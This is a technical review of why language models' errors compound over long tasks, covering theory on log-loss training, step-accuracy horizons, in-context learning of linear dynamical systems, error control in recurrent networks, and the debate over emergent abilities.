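$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_{z}\left(\sqrt{P(z)} - \sqrt{Q(z)}\right)^2$$

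$D$ ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with no sequence in common. For any task that scores outputs between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most $D$ below the average score of outputs from the true source. A bound on $D$ therefore limits the model's shortfall on tasks as well as its prediction error.

Suppose first that the family of models contains the true source. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a result from 2024 by Dylan Foster and others for this case. Training by next-token log-probability on $n$ sequences gives, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

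$$D^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models in the family. The length $H$ does not appear. With a million candidate models, 100,000 training sequences and $\delta = 0.01$, the average score is within 0.02 of the best, whether outputs have ten tokens or ten thousand. This does assume that the family itself doesn't grow with $H$, which holds if a model reuses the same parameters at every position.

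If the family is misspecified, the guarantee takes the form

$$D^2(\text{trained model}) \le C \cdot D^2(\text{best model in the family}) + \text{a term that vanishes as } n \to \infty$$

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that $C$ is at most of order $H \ln W/\delta$, where $W$ limits how many times more probable a token can be under the true source than under a model in the family. Retraining on separate parts of the data and choosing among the results removes the factor $1/\delta$. They also show, using a family of only two models, that the factor $H$ is unavoidable.

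In a numerical version of the example, outputs are 1,000 tokens long and $W = 2$. The right output is 1,000 "b"s for one prompt in a thousand, which we call rare, and 1,000 "a"s for every other prompt.

- Model 1 is perfect except on the rare prompts, where it gives "a" and "b" equal probability at every token. It fails on 0.1% of prompts.
- Model 2 is perfect except on a particular 69% of prompts, where it gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time. It fails on about 14% of prompts.

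Model 1 is clearly better, but training selects model 2. On a rare prompt, model 1 loses $\ln 2$ nats at each of 1,000 tokens, which averages 0.69 nats per sequence over all prompts. Model 2 loses only $\ln 1.25$ nats on each prompt it can get wrong, for an average of 0.15 nats. The log-probability loss includes a penalty for every bad token in a failed output, even though a user would count the whole output as one failure. If the outputs were shorter than about 220 tokens, training on the same prompts would select model 1.

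A second lower bound covers families that don't share parameters between positions. For these families, $C$ still grows at least in proportion to $H$ under any method that fits one position after another, whatever loss it uses at each position. Rohatgi and colleagues point out a weakness in this result. The best model in their construction has a squared distance of only $2^{-H}$ from the truth, so the error is negligible for long sequences even after multiplying by $H$. The example with two models does not have this weakness.

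The penalty comes from the training method. An estimator that compares whole sequences achieves a constant $C$ for any length, but it is impractical to compute. For simple linear models of token probabilities, Rohatgi and colleagues show that no efficient algorithm can do much better than a factor of $H$, under a standard cryptographic assumption. For two-token vocabularies, they reduce the factor to $H/K$ by learning blocks of $K$ tokens at once, but the computation required rises steeply with $K$.

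These results come close to a token version of the linear argument. In both, errors grow with length when the model family is misspecified, but not when it is correct. The cap on loss from a finite vocabulary causes no difficulty, because $D^2$ cannot exceed 2. However, in the linear theorem every model below the threshold fails, whereas here a good model is available and training does not find it. These results also have no parameter threshold. If larger families come steadily closer to the truth, the bound falls steadily, and the length over which it guarantees good outputs grows roughly as one over the best model's squared distance from the truth. A jump would require the family to first include the true source at a particular size, which is implausible for text.

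### A formula for the length of tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, study execution directly. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The probability of completing $H$ steps is then $p^H$. Setting this equal to a required success rate $s$ and taking logarithms gives the longest task the model can complete at that rate:

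$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

For $s = 0.5$, a step accuracy of 0.99 gives $H = 69$ steps, and 0.999 gives 693. When $p$ is close to 1, $H$ is about $0.69/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the task. Improving from 99% to 99.5% adds only half a percentage point on a test of single steps, but it raises $H$ from 69 to 138 steps.

These steps differ from those of a linear forecast, where a forecaster with a coefficient of 0.99 passes on a small error every time. A model that writes "57" passes on exactly 57, however uncertain the prediction was. Writing down a token therefore removes small errors completely, but it turns the occasional large one into a wrong number that stays in the calculation.

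### Experiments with running sums

To test execution separately from planning and knowledge, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They tested the openly available Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion) models and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning.

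All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even Qwen3-32B fell below 50% success within 15 turns. If its step accuracy had been constant, it would have been at most 0.955. Within each family, larger models lasted for considerably more turns, and the gains from size did not appear to diminish.

The running total is a linear system with one persistent mode, since every number added stays in the total. The correct rule, "add the new number", has no adjustable parameters, so representing it cannot require billions of them. When Sinha and colleagues tested the skills separately, the models could look up numbers and add pairs almost perfectly, but they failed when they had to do both while keeping track of the total. A shortage of parameters might still cause this failure in a real network, but the number of persistent modes doesn't explain it.

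The assumption of constant step accuracy also turned out to be wrong. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on, even though Sinha and colleagues judged each turn by whether the model had correctly updated its own previous answer. They separated two causes by replacing the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors:

- With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start but improved steadily with model size. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect.
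- With more errors in the history, accuracy at turn 100 fell further, and even the largest of these models made more mistakes after seeing their own apparent mistakes. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning.

The test in which the model is given an error-free history and has to produce only the next answer is the closest match to the linear theorems, because it measures next-step prediction late in a task. Small models got worse as the task got longer and large ones did not, as Ziemann and colleagues would expect, but the improvement with model size was gradual.

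Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single answer. DeepSeek-V3, with about 670 billion parameters, could not complete four steps without it, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. At a success rate of 80%, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432. By the formula, GPT-5's figure corresponds to about one mistake in 10,000 steps. A majority vote over many direct answers, using about as many tokens as a reasoned answer, helped much less.

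### Later tests

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) measured nine models on four kinds of task, including following a hidden chain by looking up each link. The formula's shape, in which accuracy falls by a constant factor with each step, fitted best in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some length and then collapsed, which is a threshold in task length rather than model size. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87% of trials with 8 links. Constant step accuracy would have given about 76% with 16 links, but the model succeeded in only 13%.

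Mittal also found that accuracy per step falls within a run. In long runs, it averaged 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last. Among the open models, step reliability rose with the number of parameters, but its correlation with the logarithm of that number was only 0.36. One possible remedy is to show the model only its most recent turns. This helped with Sinha and colleagues' running sums, where the model needs only the last total from its history, but a shortened history made performance fall faster in Mittal's tasks.

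Other recent studies confirm that long procedures are difficult for models, though not always for the reason the formula assumes. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) reports that accuracy on arithmetic procedures, averaged across models, was about 43% lower at 95 steps than at 5, and that models rarely corrected a wrong first answer. According to *LEAD* (2026), one step that a model consistently gets wrong can make success almost impossible, even with majority voting and reliable performance on every other step. In such cases, average step accuracy is a poor guide to the horizon.

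*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a successful long computation as evidence against pessimism about compounding errors. Its system executed MD5, a standard algorithm for computing a file's digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls, using repeated answers and voting to make the basic arithmetic reliable. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a 98% chance of completing 196 steps when step accuracy is 0.9999.

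The strongest models still lose accuracy on long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests whether models can write code for working 3D scenes. In one group of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about a fifth as high on tasks with 13 steps as on those with few. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for coding agents, so the horizon can change considerably without a change in the number of parameters.

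### Telling compounding from a parameter threshold

The formula can make a smooth improvement look abrupt. On a task of 100 steps, success rises from 10% to 90% as step accuracy goes from 0.977 to 0.999. Nothing special happens at any point in between. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive a curve of this kind for answers that count only if all $T$ tokens are right. They assume that the avoidable loss per token falls as a power of training compute $C$ (the total amount of calculation), which gives

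$$\text{accuracy} = e^{-A\,C^{-\alpha}\,T}$$

Against the logarithm of compute, this is an S-shaped curve with no critical size.

How steep it is depends on how fast the step error falls, and the length of the task hardly matters:

| Steps in the task | Step error at 10% success | Step error at 90% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21% | 1.05% | 20 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 0.105% | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.23% | 0.0105% | 22 |

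So the error must fall about 22-fold, whatever the task's length. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes about 90 times as much compute if it follows the usual scaling law for loss. A 22-fold reduction would then take about 500 million times as much, so the rise would be gradual. Compounding explains a sharp rise only if the error on the task's own steps falls much faster than the general loss. To produce the rise in three-digit addition accuracy between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the error per step would have to fall about 11-fold while model size grew 13-fold.

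Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by training many models of closely spaced sizes and testing each on tasks of several lengths. If errors compound and the error per step falls as a power of model size, longer tasks need larger models, so the curve of success against the logarithm of size moves to the right as tasks get longer but keeps nearly the same shape. If a parameter threshold causes the jump, it should stay near one model size and become sharper as tasks get longer, as it did in the linear simulation with four persistent modes.

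The horizon would also differ between the two explanations. Under compounding with a power law, it rises steadily with model size, whereas under a threshold it stays short below the critical size and becomes very long just above it. Researchers would also need to measure step accuracy, $p$, with a correct history, because a jump in $p$ would also make the horizon jump, and the formula doesn't determine how $p$ depends on size.

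The available data fit the steady rise better, since horizons in the running-sum experiments increased with model size within each family, and accuracy improved gradually when the history contained no errors. But Sinha and colleagues had at most four sizes per family and declined to fit a scaling law, so a jump between two of those sizes remains possible. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines with task length. It lists as an open question whether reliability on such tasks scales at all.

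## What trained networks do on linear systems

The parameter threshold applies to a predictor that uses one fixed matrix for the whole sequence. A transformer can instead infer the matrix from the sequence as it processes it, without storing parameters for that particular system. When researchers trained transformers on linear systems, some abilities appeared abruptly at a certain point in training rather than at a certain model size. In recurrent networks, which process a sequence by repeatedly updating a hidden vector, the form of the update can matter more than the size of the network.

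### A predictor that estimates the system as it reads

Suppose that a predictor faces a single mode, $x_{t+1} = a x_t + w_t$, with shocks of variance 1, and re-estimates the coefficient at every step by least squares:

$$\hat{a}_t = \frac{\sum_{s<t} x_{s+1}x_s}{\sum_{s<t} x_s^2}$$

This rule has no adjustable parameters and works for any $a$. On a random walk, the estimate improves faster than the state grows, and the average excess error in a typical run is roughly $2\ln T/T$. After 10,000 steps this is about 0.002, compared with 5,000 for always predicting zero. For a growing mode with eigenvalue 1.1, the estimate improves at the same rate as the state grows, so the excess error settles at about 0.21 per step. Because this error is still bounded, a predictor of this kind has no parameter threshold on a single mode.

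For a state with $n$ dimensions, the same method must keep two $n \times n$ tables of running sums in memory, and a transformer's stored history has room for them.

In-context learning means inferring a rule from the sequence being read, without changing the model's weights. Earlier research showed that transformers can do this for linear regression with independent examples. Ziemann and colleagues leave open what happens when the examples arrive one after another and may come from a non-ergodic system.

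A system without noise makes the difference between the two kinds of predictor especially clear. Let the state be a list of five numbers, and let a fixed orthogonal matrix $U$ multiply it at every step. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, so all five eigenvalues have magnitude 1 and every mode persists. Six consecutive observations contain five pairs of a state and its successor, which are usually enough to solve for the matrix:

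$$U = \begin{bmatrix} x_1 & x_2 & x_3 & x_4 & x_5 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} x_0 & x_1 & x_2 & x_3 & x_4 \end{bmatrix}^{-1}$$

A predictor that solves this equation makes no errors from the seventh observation on. A predictor with one stored matrix would need ten adjustable parameters to match any such system, because orthogonal $5 \times 5$ matrices form a ten-dimensional family. It would also need refitting for each new system.

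These systems have no shocks, so the state never grows and even a badly wrong matrix gives a bounded error. Experiments on them can test whether a network learns to estimate the system, but not the original argument's claim that errors diverge in networks that are too small.

### Training on 40,000 systems

Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a GPT-2-type transformer with 2.42 million parameters on systems of this kind. They drew 40,000 random orthogonal matrices, with one starting state for each. Each training sequence had 251 positions and switched between up to 25 systems. Each segment came from one system and had a label at its start and another at its end. When a system returned later in the sequence, it continued from where it had stopped, after the same opening label. The researchers reassigned the labels at random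 for every training sequence, so the model could learn which system a label marked only from the sequence itself.

The test measured the model's squared error on systems outside the training set, so memorising the 40,000 training matrices would not have helped. Always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

| Ability | Training examples seen | How it developed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the first system in a sequence | close to the equation solver by 62.5 million | gradually |
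| Restarting on a new system | about 2 million | quickly |
| Recalling an earlier system from its label | about 15 million with one earlier system, 25 million with five | abruptly |

On the first system, the median error eventually fell to about 0.0002 at the end of the sequence. Early in training, the model did much worse on the third system in a sequence than on the first, because the earlier segments interfered with its predictions. This interference began to fade at about 2 million training examples, and by about 4 million the model predicted well when a new system began.

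To test recall, Daniels and colleagues showed the model ten observations from each of several systems, followed by the opening label of one of them. The model then had to predict how that system continued. Its error on the first state after the label stayed high for most of training before the transition, then dropped sharply. It learned much earlier to predict the second state after seeing the first. This order is surprising because the label and the earlier segment contain everything needed to predict both states.

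### Two mechanisms for one task

This is probably because the model predicts the two states in different ways. To predict the first state, it has to use the label to find the right system. To predict the second, it can ignore the label and check which earlier system would have produced the first state. If applying $U_1$ to the last state of system 1 gives that first state, system 1 has resumed. Daniels and colleagues compare this matching to Bayesian inference, in which new evidence determines how likely each candidate is.

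They separated the two mechanisms by altering the test sequences:

- When they used the label of the wrong earlier system, the error on the first state rose sharply late in training, at about the time it would normally have fallen. Errors on later states barely changed.
- They also constructed sequences in which every earlier system would reach the same next state, so that this state could not reveal which system had resumed. The model still learned to predict it. But with two earlier systems, its error on the following state stayed near 1, compared with about 0.01 normally, although the label identified the system.
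- When they used a label that had not yet appeared in the sequence, the model continued to predict the second and third states well until about 30 million examples. Its errors then rose abruptly, as if it had begun to treat the segment as a new system.
- When they put an old label in front of a new system, the model still started afresh from the second state on.

The first two results show that the model uses the label to predict the first state and matching to predict the later ones. The third shows that late in training an unfamiliar label also affects later predictions, so the separation is not complete.

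In the normal test, the error on the first state stayed at about 0.015 as the number of earlier systems increased to 19, while errors on later states grew. This also fits the explanation, since looking up a label need not get harder with more systems, whereas matching requires telling more candidates apart.

Daniels and colleagues then searched for the few internal connections that each prediction needs. Out of 32,936 connections, 200 were enough to predict the first state with an error of 0.01, and 40 were enough to predict the second with an error of 0.02. The two sets shared no connections, and each did badly on the other's task. This evidence is weaker than that from the altered sequences, because it comes from a single arrangement of test systems and an earlier model trained on a less even sample of matrices.

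Daniels and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use labels so late because matching already predicts most positions well. The training loss is an average over positions, so little of it depends on the one state in each segment that only the label helps predict.

The researchers also looked for this pattern in OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, using checkpoints saved during training. Each checkpoint was given two Spanish sentences with English translations, labeled only "X:" and "Y:", and had to translate a third. Accuracy on the first token of the translation jumped after about 50,000 training steps. Accuracy on the second token was higher and rose more gradually. When the labels were "Spanish:" and "English:", the gap in accuracy between the two tokens disappeared. The earlier checkpoints could therefore begin a translation, but they could not infer from the two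 examples alone that translation was the task. Model size stayed fixed throughout training in both the transformer and OLMo-2, so crossing a parameter threshold cannot explain either jump.

### The same transition at four sizes

Daniels and colleagues also trained models with 212,000, 701,000 and 10.7 million parameters. All of them learned to recall, so if this task has a critical size, it is below 212,000 parameters. The smallest model has fewer parameters than the 400,000 numbers needed to specify the training matrices (ten per matrix). Larger models learned to recall after fewer examples.

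The models differ much less when compared by loss. Daniels and colleagues use what they call the pretraining loss, which is the average squared error on freshly mixed sequences from unseen systems rather than a cross-entropy. Recall of the first state began at a loss of about 0.065 in all four models, and accurate prediction of the second state at slightly more than 0.1. The 0.065 figure comes from one of the paper's two plots of first-state recall against loss. In the other, the smallest model makes the transition at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. As the researchers point out, the overall similarity across models broadly agrees with loss thresholds reported for language models.

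These results suggest how a critical training time could be mistaken for a critical model size. Suppose we train all four models on the same number of examples and stop when the larger ones have learned recall and the smaller ones have not. A plot of recall against size would show a jump. With more training, the jump would move to a smaller size and eventually disappear, whereas a parameter threshold of the kind Ziemann and colleagues describe would stay in place.

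The differences in timing may not be due to size alone, because the training settings also differed. The smallest model processed 2,048 sequences per update, while the 2.42-million-parameter model processed 512 and had a learning rate about a tenth as high. Daniels and colleagues had not checked whether their way of adjusting the learning rate was the best one.

### Sudden learning in a model of fixed size

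In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) show mathematically how abrupt learning can happen at a fixed model size. They study a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, and the linear version leaves out the usual nonlinear step. The layer receives independent input-output pairs from an unknown linear rule and has to predict the output for a new input.

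Under their simplifying assumptions, the layer learns each direction of the input data separately. Let $a$ measure its progress in one direction and $a_\infty$ be the final value. With equal starting values for the two weights involved, progress follows a logistic equation:

$$\tau\,\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\left(1 - \frac{a}{a_\infty}\right), \qquad \tau \propto \frac{1}{s^2}$$

Here $s$ is the variance of the input in that direction. Progress is slow at first because the growth rate is proportional to $a$, which starts small. Starting from 0.01% of the final value, the layer takes $3.5\tau$ to reach 10% and another $2.2\tau$ to reach 90%. A smaller starting value lengthens the wait but doesn't change the speed of the rise. Halving the variance makes both the wait and the rise four times as long, so directions with different variances are learned at different times, and the loss falls in a series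 of drops with plateaus between them.

This equation probably does not explain the late recall in Daniels and colleagues' transformer. Their states vary equally in all five directions, which would give every direction the same timescale, and the delay seems to come from competition between two mechanisms. But the equation shows that even a very simple model can have plateaus and sudden improvements with a fixed number of parameters.

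### How many layers the calculation needs

A transformer that estimates a system while reading has to carry out something like least squares inside its layers, and this may require a minimum depth. Cole, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers*, study noisy systems with eigenvalues between 0 and 1. For such a system, least squares involves solving the equation $Xz = x_T$, where $X$ is the average of $x_t x_t^\top$ over the sequence. They construct a transformer with linear attention that starts from $z = 0$ and makes one correction per layer, with a fixed step size $\alpha$:

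$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,(x_T - Xz)$$

Each correction shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor, so a number of layers proportional to $\ln T$ is enough to reduce the expected squared error of the final prediction to order $\ln T/T$ for every system in the set. All layers except the last make the same correction, so they could in principle share their parameters. A longer sequence would then require more computation but hardly any more parameters.

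A single layer cannot do this, at least in the simplified form that Cole and colleagues analyse. Suppose the state is one number with eigenvalue $w$ and noise of variance 1. As the sequence gets longer, the layer's prediction approaches

$$\frac{\beta_1 w + \beta_2}{1 - w^2}\;x_T$$

where training can adjust $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The correct prediction is $w x_T$. To be right for every $w$, the layer would need $\beta_1 w + \beta_2 = w - w^3$, and a straight line cannot follow a cubic curve. Some error remains however long the sequence is.

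The size of that error depends on the range of eigenvalues. If $w$ can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the best choice of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ has a worst-case excess error of about 0.018. If $w$ can be as high as 0.99, this rises to 0.67. On the wider range, always multiplying the last state by 0.89 lowers the worst case to 0.50. The simplified layer cannot represent even that rule, so the result is weak evidence about a full transformer layer.

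One layer of linear attention is enough when the examples are independent. The inputs then have the same covariance in every task, so training can store its inverse in the weights. In a dynamical system, the variance of the state is $1/(1-w^2)$, which depends on the unknown eigenvalue $w$, so the model has to compute the inverse for each sequence. Sequential data is therefore harder for a shallow model, which partly answers the question that Ziemann and colleagues left open.

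Cole and colleagues do not show that the depth has to grow with $T$. Whether a constant number of layers would be enough remains an open question. Their theorems cover only fading modes and concern what a transformer can represent, not what it learns in training.

### Recurrent networks that cannot correct their errors

Recurrent networks have a different problem with persistent modes. Many recent ones, including Mamba, use affine updates. For a given input, such an update multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix and adds a term that depends only on the input. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that a network with affine updates cannot both keep an exact memory of a discrete state and correct errors in that memory.

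One of their tasks is like following three cups that someone keeps rearranging. There are six possible arrangements, each input is a rearrangement, and the network has to report the current arrangement after every input. Take a series of inputs that always leaves the cups as they were, such as the same swap twice. Let $c_g$ be the hidden vector that stands for arrangement $g$. A network that tracks the cups exactly must return every $c_g$ to itself. If the combined effect of the inputs is $h \mapsto Ah + b$, then for any two arrangements

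$$A(c_g - c_{g'}) = (Ac_g + b) - (Ac_{g'} + b) = c_g - c_{g'}$$

So $A$ leaves every difference between arrangements unchanged, which means that its eigenvalue in those directions is 1. A persistent mode like this preserves the information the network needs, but it also preserves at full size any small error that moves the hidden vector from one arrangement towards another.

Small errors from imperfect training then add up. If each round's error moves the hidden vector towards the wrong arrangement by 0.1% of the distance between the two arrangements, the vector is halfway there after 500 rounds. A nonlinear update can prevent this by pulling the vector back towards the nearest valid arrangement.

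Chung and colleagues trained networks on sequences of up to 60 inputs and tested them on up to 1,000. Each entry in the table is the greatest length at which the best of 81 runs had at least 90% accuracy. The runs included networks with hidden states of 32, 64 and 128 numbers.

| Network | Update | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | affine | did not learn | did not learn |
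| Mamba | affine | did not learn | did not learn |
| Negative Mamba | affine | 100 | 200 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | affine | 400 | 200 |
| Token-gated network | affine | 500 | 1,000 |
| State-gated network | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Tanh network | nonlinear | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The tanh network differs from the linear one only in applying a fixed S-shaped function to the hidden vector after each update. This function adds no parameters, yet the tanh network stays accurate at 1,000 steps while the linear one fails to learn even the training lengths. Doubling the number of layers, which does add parameters, helped some affine networks but made Gated DeltaProduct worse.

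Affine networks did better on the easier task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, and several reached 1,000 steps. In that task, an uncorrected error can only change sign at each odd input, and the answer stays right as long as the error remains small.

The drift also predicted when networks would fail. Chung and colleagues divided the spread of the hidden vectors for one arrangement by the distance between arrangements. On the cups task, the step at which this ratio reached one half had a correlation of 0.87 with the length at which accuracy failed, with both on logarithmic scales. If larger networks drift less, their horizon should lengthen in proportion to one over the drift, without a threshold.

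This kind of correction works only when there is a limited set of valid states to return to. The position of a random walk can be any number, so a network cannot recognise a slightly wrong one. The theorem also does not cover transformers, which are not recurrent.

An experiment on nonlinear systems provides further evidence that architecture can matter more than size. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) trained models on systems that collapse once a setting passes a critical value, such as a food chain in which the predator dies out. The training data came only from settings at which the system survives. Transformers with about a million trained parameters forecast the system well at those settings but never predicted the collapse at a new one, and changing their size did not help. Reservoir computers, which are recurrent networks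 in which only the output weights are trained, predicted the collapse with about a thousand trained parameters. The two kinds of model differ in much more than size, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

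## Reports of abrupt abilities in language models, and the objection from scoring

The abrupt abilities that Wei and colleagues described in 2022 fit the theory of Ziemann and colleagues poorly. Many of those abilities need no long-range prediction, and models could do one long calculation at a far smaller size than a short one. Other researchers argue that all-or-nothing scoring creates much of the abruptness. The linear explanation, by contrast, predicts a jump in a continuous measure of error, so changing the scoring should not remove it.

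### The 2022 list

Wei and colleagues used published scores rather than training models themselves. They collected scores for several model families, each covering a range of sizes, and looked for tasks on which the smaller models scored at chance and the larger ones clearly above it. They also included techniques, such as writing out intermediate steps, that helped only models above a certain size.

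| Ability | Family | Method | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | prompting | 13 billion |
| The same, in a mixed arithmetic test | LaMDA | prompting | 68 billion |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | prompting | 175 billion |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Chinchilla | prompting | 70 billion |
| TruthfulQA, questions that invite common errors | Gopher | prompting | 280 billion |
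| Word in Context, whether a word means the same in two sentences | PaLM | prompting | 540 billion |
| Maths word problems with written reasoning (chain of thought) | LaMDA | prompting | 68 billion |
| Eight-digit addition with written steps (a scratchpad) | LaMDA | fine-tuning | 40 million |

Prompting shows the model a few examples of the task in its input without changing its weights, while fine-tuning trains it further on the task. Wei and colleagues say in their text that chain of thought starts to help at roughly 100 billion parameters, but their list gives 68 billion. The 40 million figure is also uncertain, because their table of models gives 57 million parameters for the same amount of training.

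The sizes are rough. The next Gopher model below 280 billion parameters had 7.1 billion, so the TruthfulQA threshold could lie anywhere between the two. The sizes also mark the first sign of an ability rather than mastery of it, since the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got only 8% of three-digit additions right.

The same task could also require different model sizes in different families. On the mixed arithmetic test, GPT-3 improved at 13 billion parameters, while LaMDA still scored near zero at 29 billion. Training these two models took nearly identical amounts of computation, so neither parameters nor computation alone determined the threshold.

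### Smaller thresholds in later models

The model size needed for some abilities fell within months. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored near chance, but PaLM with 62 billion scored above it. At first, fine-tuning models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters. Other researchers then achieved similar behaviour in a model with 11 billion parameters by using a different architecture, and in one with 1.3 billion by using human feedback.

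There seems to be no comparable list for the small models of 2025 and 2026, but a few results show how far the required sizes have fallen. In 2022, models with about 7 billion parameters scored no better than chance on MMLU. Experiments by Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, imply that the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024, was already above chance, though it is nearly fifty times smaller than the successful Chinchilla model. Newer training can also outweigh size on tasks that combine several facts. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) found that LLaMA-3 with 8 billion parameters beat LLaMA-2 with 13 billion on such tasks, though they ran only 15 trials per model.

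Berti and colleagues describe a much larger 2025 study in which Sun and Wang found no sharp transition with model size on any of twelve benchmarks. Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU, and 4,569 on six harder ones. Gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier set and 84 billion on the harder one. However, pooling thousands of models would hide jumps that occur at a different size in each family.

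### What the linear explanation predicts for these tasks

Under the linear explanation, a task should need a large model if it depends on many persistent features of a long sequence. Word in Context, TruthfulQA and MMLU don't seem to depend on such features, but they needed some of the largest models on the list. Word in Context depends on two sentences. TruthfulQA and MMLU mostly test knowledge from training, which a model stores in its weights and does not have to carry through the text.

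Wei and colleagues also found that the share of BIG-Bench tasks that were emergent was highest for analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding, and relatively low for arithmetic. Most labels covered fewer than 20 tasks, so this ranking is tentative. Every model stayed at chance on a large fraction of the tasks labelled "multi-step" or "context length". These failures are consistent with the linear explanation if all the models were below the threshold, but they aren't evidence for it.

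Eight-digit addition is the hardest entry to reconcile with the explanation. Within the LaMDA family, the scratchpad began to help with it at 40 million parameters, while prompted models began to succeed on the mixed arithmetic test at 68 billion, a size 1,700 times larger. If we take the informal version of the theorem literally, so that the parameter count equals the square of the number of persistent modes, and assume that the whole model is used for the task, these sizes would correspond to about 6,300 and 261,000 modes. It is hard to see why the shorter sums in the mixed test should have forty times as many persistent modes.

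The comparison is unequal because the scratchpad models were trained on the task and wrote out their work. But in the theorem, the learner can also fit all its parameters to the system it has to predict, so fine-tuning is closer to the theorem's conditions than prompting is. That makes 40 million parameters the most relevant threshold on the list.

Addition may not have a persistent mode. When we add from the right, we only need to remember whether the previous column produced a carry. That carry affects the next one only if the two digits in the current column add up to nine, which happens for 10 of the 100 possible pairs. On random digits, a carry's influence therefore shrinks about tenfold per column, much like a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.1.

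Representing the calculation also takes very few parameters. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a five-parameter transformer, designed by an AI agent, that got all 10,010 test additions of ten-digit numbers right. It has one layer and works out each carry from the digits it has already written. The agent chose the parameters directly, so this result doesn't show how large a network must be to learn addition from text.

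Wei and colleagues suggest that a task with $l$ sequential steps may need a number of layers proportional to $l$. This fits the arithmetic results better. A model that answers directly has to complete every dependent step inside its layers. With a scratchpad, it writes down each result and reads it back, so its layers need to handle only one step at a time. This could explain why eight-digit sums with a scratchpad needed a smaller model than three-digit sums without one. The suggestion doesn't explain why TruthfulQA and Word in Context needed large models, or why chain of thought helped only large models.

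### The objection from scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that a model's chance of getting each token right can rise smoothly with size while its score on the whole task appears to jump. Suppose the loss per token on a task, $L$, follows a power law in the number of parameters. The probability of a correct token is $p = e^{-L}$. If errors are independent, all $k$ tokens of an answer are right with probability $p^k$, as in the formula for tasks with many steps, and $k(1-p)$ tokens are wrong on average.

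For a numerical case, take answers with five tokens and let the loss fall fourfold with each tenfold increase in size:

| Parameters | Loss per token | Correct tokens | Fully correct answers | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2 | 14% | 0.005% | 4.3 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 | 61% | 8% | 2.0 |
| 100 billion | 0.125 | 88% | 54% | 0.6 |
| 1 trillion | 0.031 | 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

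Exact-match scoring uses the fourth column. On that measure, the smallest model seems to have no ability, and the largest gain comes between 10 and 100 billion parameters. But the number of wrong tokens falls most between the two smallest models.

Having few test questions adds to the effect. The smallest model answers about one question in 22,000 correctly, so it will almost certainly score zero on a test with 1,000 questions.

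Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump even for one-token answers. If a model raises its probability for the correct option from 45% to 55% on a two-option question, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between 1 and the probability of the correct option, only improves from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account in several ways:

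- They gave four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions. Accuracy on answers with four or five digits appeared to jump. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the same outputs showed steady improvement. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.
- In BIG-Bench, at most 5 of the 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible jumps. Two methods, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that Jason Wei had labelled emergent.
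- For LaMDA, they rescored multiple-choice tasks that showed jumps, and the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.
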